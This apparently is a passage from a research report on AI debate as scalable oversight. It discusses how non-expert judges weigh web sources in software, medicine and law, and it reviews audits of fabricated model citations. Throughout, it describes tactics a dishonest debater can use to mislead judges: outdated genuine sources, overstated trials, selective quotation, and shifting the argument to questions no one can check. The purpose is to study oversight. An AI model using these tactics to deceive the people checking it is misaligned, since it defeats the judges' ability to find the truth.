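| Question | Honest debater finds a source | Dishonest debater finds a source | Accuracy without rebuttal | Accuracy with rebuttal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common misconception | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
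| Obscure technical question | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Without rebuttal, the judge does little better than guessing on either the misconception or the obscure question. Rebuttal helps a great deal with the misconception, because there is usually a bad source to discredit. It hardly helps with the obscure question, because the judge usually has no source from either side. Unless more searching finds a page that answers that question, the debaters need another kind of evidence, such as a test they can run.

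Models may cite papers even when they lack good sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) asked three models about unsolved problems in biomedical research. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim attached to them, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it. Another model made these assessments from titles and abstracts alone, so it may have missed support in the full papers. A second assessor model found that 10.6% did not support the claim. A non-expert who sees a real paper beside each claim could easily assume that researchers have settled a question that is still open.

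Planted pages may also work better on obscure questions, since fewer genuine pages contradict them, as in the data voids that Aslett and colleagues described. An honest debater who finds only one page supporting its opponent can warn the judge that nobody has confirmed its claim. But a correct answer to an obscure question may also have only one source, so the judge can't reject an answer for that reason alone.

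## Sources and checks in software engineering, medicine and law

An honest debater can best answer a bad source by offering a check that the judge can carry out, and the available checks depend on the field. A judge can run a program to see what it does, but can't run a medical trial during a debate. In law, a rule can stop applying the day a higher court rejects it. In all three fields, the web has many genuine pages that were correct when written but are now wrong.

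### Running the code

In a debate about software, each side can cite official documentation, bug reports, source code, forum answers and blog posts. It can also give the judge a program to run. When the question is what a program does, running it gives better evidence than any page, because neither debater can dispute the output. The judges in the New York University coding pilots had a search box, although running the function would have settled the question.

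A judge can use a test without understanding the program. If a dishonest debater claims that a sorting function works on every list, the other can disprove the claim with one list that the function leaves out of order, even if the first debater offers a hundred that it sorts correctly. But the judge must know the correct output, which is much less obvious for a tax calculation than for a sorted list.

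The tests can be wrong. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of coding tasks, Elasky and colleagues found tasks whose automatic tests didn't match the written instructions, so a program that follows the instructions may fail. The researchers found these mismatches by reading the debaters' arguments, so debate can also expose a bad test.

Many software questions are about what programmers can rely on, which a test may not show. Suppose the question is whether the current version of the programming language Python guarantees that a dictionary (a store of labelled values) keeps its entries in the order they were added. It does, and the honest debater can cite the 2018 release notes for Python 3.7, the version that made this an official part of the language.

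The dishonest debater can cite the official release notes for Python 3.6, from 2016. That version also kept the order, but its developers described this as a detail of how they had built it and told programmers not to rely on it. The debater can also cite many genuine older forum answers that contain the same warning.

Running a program doesn't help here, because if the judge adds three entries to a dictionary and prints them, they come out in order in both versions. A non-expert can decide between the two answers by comparing the version number on each page with the version in the question. But an outdated official page looks as authoritative as a current one, so the judge might not think to check, and the honest debater has to point out the version number.

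Questions about security, performance and design are harder. A working attack proves that a system is insecure, so the honest debater can win quickly when that is the correct answer. If the system is secure, even many failed attacks don't prove it, and the dishonest debater can keep suggesting weaknesses that nobody has time to rule out.

On performance questions, each debater can run a speed test on data that suits its side. If one database reads records faster and another writes them faster, both debaters can show the judge an honest measurement, so the judge has to know which kind of work the question is about. Design questions, such as whether a small company should split its program into separate services, often have no test. The available sources are mostly opinions and accounts of what worked for other companies.

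### When a judge can use a critic's objection

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a strong critic's objections improved weaker judges' labels on code and logic puzzles in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A good objection to a program gave an input on which it failed, so the judge didn't have to find one and could work through that case instead of the whole program.

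The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where the critic helped, judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts the researchers reviewed. Qwen3-4B, the judge in one of the two pairings where the critic didn't help, had done so in only 25–53%.

All five critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two of them still didn't help, so being better at checking was not enough. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and the successful ones also used the most capable models, so they can't tell whether their two conditions or general ability explains the success. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. In one pairing, a simpler prompt cut it from 14.0 points to 7.3.

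The critics were also free to agree with a solution, whereas a dishonest debater has to defend the wrong answer, so the experiment is better evidence that judges can use sincere objections than that they can resist misleading ones. Checking an objection may also take more skill when it relies on web sources. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on the number zero by trying zero, but if the claim is that the program depends on a library with a known security flaw, the judge has to find the report and work out whether the flaw affects this program.

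### A genuine medical guideline for the wrong answer

A debater in medicine can cite trials, reviews that combine many trials, guidelines from professional bodies and websites written for patients. A non-expert can confirm that a paper exists and contains the quoted result, but will find it much harder to decide what that result means for a particular patient, because studies conflict and their participants may be unusual, like the plasma donors in one of the COVID-19 debates.

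Suppose the question is whether parents should keep peanut away from a baby with severe eczema until the age of three, to prevent a peanut allergy. Current US guidance is not to wait. The dishonest debater can cite the American Academy of Pediatrics, which in 2000 recommended this delay for babies at high risk of allergies.

The honest debater can cite a 2015 trial in which researchers randomly assigned 640 high-risk babies to eat or avoid peanut. Those who ate it were far less likely to develop peanut allergy. The debater can also cite the US guidelines that followed in 2017, which recommend introducing peanut to these babies at about four to six months, generally after an allergy test.

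The judge can see that one recommendation is 17 years newer, which is a useful clue, but the honest debater should also show that the new guidelines cover the same babies and explain why the advice changed. The debate would have been harder to judge in 2010. In 2008, the Academy had dropped its advice to delay peanut because there was no convincing evidence that waiting prevented allergies, but by 2010 nobody had completed a large trial showing that eating peanut early prevented them.

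A new study can also support a wrong answer if a debater overstates its findings. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two AI models, GPT and Gemini, drafted updates to a treatment guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Both tended to overstate the evidence, often calling modest effects "practice-changing". Gemini often presented treatments tested in early-phase trials as if they were already standard care. GPT's drafts contained 62 errors, including 12 invented studies, and Gemini's contained 36.

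Neither model had a reason to mislead anyone. A debater assigned to argue that an experimental drug is standard treatment could do the same on purpose, with an accurate quotation from a real trial. The honest debater can reply that the trial was early and that no guideline has adopted the drug. To accept this reply, the judge has to know that early trials mainly test safety and dosage and often involve few patients.

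### What audits of medical citations found

*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a medical source can exist and support a claim but still be inadequate for the user's situation. The old peanut advice is an example.

AI models differ greatly in how often they cite sources that don't exist. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested models on questions about a birth condition that surgeons can repair. Reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations referred to guidelines only in general terms, without the details needed to find them.

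*Trust, truth and transparency*, an audit of AI answers about surgery, tested nine models. It found no invented references from five of them, but 34% of Grok 3's references were invented. Some of the invented references looked like pages from respected institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.

A judge may also be unable to find a real reference because its details are wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 references that the model gave for recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines. About 7% were invented, but only 49% were free of errors. The most common error, found in 37% of references, was a wrong PMID, the number that identifies a paper in the PubMed database. A judge who typed in a wrong number could find an unrelated paper and conclude that an honest debater had made up its source.

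A program can catch most problems of this kind before a debate starts, but checking whether a source supports a statement is harder. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that compares each statement in an answer with the source cited for it. The researchers applied it to seven models, using 800 common medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers contained something that the sources didn't fully support. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors who independently assessed the citations reached similar results.

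Web search has not solved the problem. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a September 2026 audit, put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI summaries above the search results. After correcting for errors by the model that did the checking, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements (95% confidence interval 45–69%). One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

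The researchers also scored the summaries against doctors' lists of what a good answer should include. Summaries whose citations supported more of their statements did not score higher for accuracy, and summaries with no citations did about as well as the rest. This may be because Gemini, the model that wrote the summaries, answers from memory and then looks for pages to cite. Measurement error could also have hidden a modest link, since one model judged the support and another judged the accuracy.

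If this result carries over to debates, a judge can't pick the right answer by counting well-supported statements. An honest debater might remember the correct treatment but give a poor citation for it, while a dishonest one might accurately quote an outdated guideline.

Family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they check AI answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, and also look at the sources. Non-experts have only the sources, and in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 20 minutes of research on surgery and law did not make people more accurate than the model they were checking.

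### Working out what most studies show

One paper is often a poor guide to what a field has concluded. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 718 claims from expert-maintained databases. Most of the claims came from molecular biology, such as whether one protein activates another, and the rest came from astronomy and nuclear physics. None was about which treatment a patient should have.

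On 406 of the biology claims, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract that experts had used as a reference. Its verdict matched the consensus 60.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% when it had five abstracts from an ordinary search. Labeling every claim "supported" would have matched about 55% of the time. The model often treated a lack of clear support as evidence that the claim was false.

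Agents that kept searching did better. Across all 718 claims, the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex each matched the consensus 68% of the time, and the researchers' own system, ProClaim, matched it 73% of the time. ProClaim records the relevant facts from each paper and whether each one supports the claim. In a test on 200 claims, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same papers in different forms. It was right 77% of the time with the list of facts, 70% with the full text where available and 65% with the abstracts.

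A judge might therefore do better with a list of what each study found than with the studies themselves. But ProClaim made its lists without arguing for a side. In a debate, each side would leave out the studies that hurt its case, and the judge would depend on the other side to add them.

Some of these claims have a published source that supports the wrong answer. All 47 false astronomy claims concern planets that researchers reported discovering but later work ruled out. A debater defending one of these claims could cite the discovery paper, and the honest debater would need the later correction. Claude Code gave the right verdict on 55% of the 102 astronomy claims and declined to decide on another 33%, so it was seldom wrong. Ai and colleagues did not test what an agent would do if it had to argue that one of the ruled-out planets existed.

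### A real case that no longer counts

In law, a debater can cite statutes, regulations, court decisions and guides written by lawyers. A decision's authority depends on which court made it, when, and how later courts have treated it. Courts sometimes overrule earlier decisions, and *LegalBench* (2023), a set of tests for legal reasoning, notes that lawyers must confirm that a case is still "good law" before relying on it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge legal AI on these points, because a real citation doesn't by itself make a claim reliable.

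Suppose a judge has to decide which test US courts apply under the federal Constitution when someone challenges an abortion restriction. One debater argues for the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The other argues for "rational basis" review, which is much easier for a restriction to pass. The second answer is correct, and the honest debater can cite *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that overruled *Casey*.

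The dishonest debater can cite another real case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the undue burden test. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, gave this wrong answer with this citation.

*Reynolds* passes several reasonable checks. The case exists, it discusses the test, and no court has overturned it. Lexis+ AI also showed the citation with a favourable symbol from LexisNexis's citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each case. The judge needed to look up *Casey*, where the rule came from, rather than *Reynolds*. That takes little time with a citator, but a non-expert is unlikely to think of it unless the honest debater explains which case to check.

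Lexis+ AI also wrongly presented a California rule about searching a driver's car as current law, citing the decision that had overturned it. Reading that decision would have exposed the error.

### Error rates of legal research tools

After a trial run with the abortion question, Magesh and colleagues tested three tools that lawyers use, each of which retrieves legal documents before it answers. This main test used 202 legal questions, most of which the researchers had written or adapted themselves, and they registered the questions in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it, even when the source was a real case.

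By this measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of questions and Westlaw to 42%. Both tools' remaining answers were incomplete. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides written by its publisher's lawyers, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at about 350 words, which left more chances for error.

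Many of the errors would be hard for a non-expert to notice. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided. In one answer, it presented a company's announcement about its customers' rights as the court's own view, when the court was only describing what the company had done. A dishonest debater could mislead in the same way by quoting the part of a decision that sets out the losing side's argument. The quotation would match the page exactly, and the debate's judge would have to read further to find out who lost.

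A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described similar errors in the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. For example, a user might ask whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and get an answer that the state's courts disagree, with a citation to a real case that doesn't support this.

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2024, and both companies have changed their products since. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so each describes particular tools at a particular time. The newer results can't show whether the 2024 error rates have risen or fallen.

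In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools that survey the laws of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Westlaw's tool was right on 58% and Lexis+ AI on 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of the researchers helped build, scored 83%. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background information that the other tools received.

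The two commercial tools made different kinds of error. Westlaw reported 596 laws that didn't exist according to the answer key, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of those that did. In a debate, the first kind is easier to expose. A debater who says that a state has a certain law should be able to quote it, and the judge can read the quotation. If a debater says that no such law exists, the judge can't search the whole legal code and has to depend on the opponent to find the right provision.

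The answer key had gaps too. It came from an annual survey that takes lawyers at the US Department of Labor more than six months. The survey listed ten states with programmes or laws to support unemployed people who start businesses. STARA found nine of those and five more that the lawyers had missed. After the researchers corrected such omissions, STARA's score rose to 92%. They made these corrections only where STARA had disagreed with the survey, so the new score isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores.

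For those five states, a dishonest debater could support the wrong answer with an official government publication. The honest debater could win by quoting the state's own law, if the judge understands that a statute outranks a federal summary of it.

### Checking a legal citation without a paid database

AI systems can do some of the checking for a judge. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real court briefs, added false, model-written case summaries, and asked several AI systems to find the errors. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of them, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

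GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the statements that misrepresented a case, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Page numbers for many cases appear only in paid databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash also flagged as false 65.9% of the 132 genuine citations that weren't in CourtListener, a free collection of US court decisions, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A judge in a web debate could likewise reject a real case because a free search didn't find it.

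CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law. A quick web search will show that the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, because the decision was widely reported. But a judge without a paid citator may find a little-known state appeals court ruling and nothing about what happened to it later. Canada's free public database, CanLII, covers nearly all court decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

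Court cases are a kind of debate with live search, in which opposing sides look for sources and an expert judge decides. Many false citations still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the hallucinations are in orders written by judges. The tracker can include only errors that somebody noticed, so it shows that checking often catches false citations but not how often they go undetected.

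Checking also takes time that people may not have. Liu and colleagues note that when a lawyer doesn't verify citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it, and that lawyers who failed to check have blamed lack of time. People without a lawyer often don't know that AI can invent cases, and they can't use the paid databases. A non-expert judge in a web debate would be in a similar position, except that the honest debater has an incentive to check the sources and could do it faster.

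### Where a decisive check exists

In each field, some questions have a check that would settle the matter and others don't.

| Question | Check that could settle it | Can a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program fail on this input? | Run the program | Yes, if the correct output is clear |
| Does this version of a language guarantee a behaviour? | Read the documentation for that version | Usually |
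| Is this system secure? | A working attack proves that it isn't, but no quick test proves that it is | Only if a debater supplies the attack |
| What does current medical guidance recommend? | Read the latest guideline | Usually, if it clearly covers the patient |
| Which of two treatments works better? | None during a debate, only a judgment about all the trials | Rarely |
| Has a court overruled this rule? | Look up the case that set the rule | Yes, with a citator and the name of the case |
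| How does a rule apply to new facts? | None until a court decides | No |

These ratings are judgments, since nobody has compared the three fields in one experiment. If they are right, non-experts would do best on questions about what a program does or what the current legal authority is, and worst on questions where an expert has to weigh conflicting evidence. A debater with the wrong answer has a reason to move the argument towards the second kind of question, for example from whether a program fails to whether its design is sound.

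An authoritative document also settles different things in each field. The Supreme Court's decisions determine which test courts apply under the Constitution, much as a story determines what happens to its characters. The undue burden test was the correct answer in 2005 because the Court had not yet overruled *Casey*. Python's developers likewise decide what their language guarantees.

A medical guideline only reports what experts believe about the body, and experts can be mistaken. A judge who checked the peanut advice in 2005 would have found it genuine, accurately quoted and still in force. The dishonest debater would have been arguing for the answer that the 2015 trial later supported.
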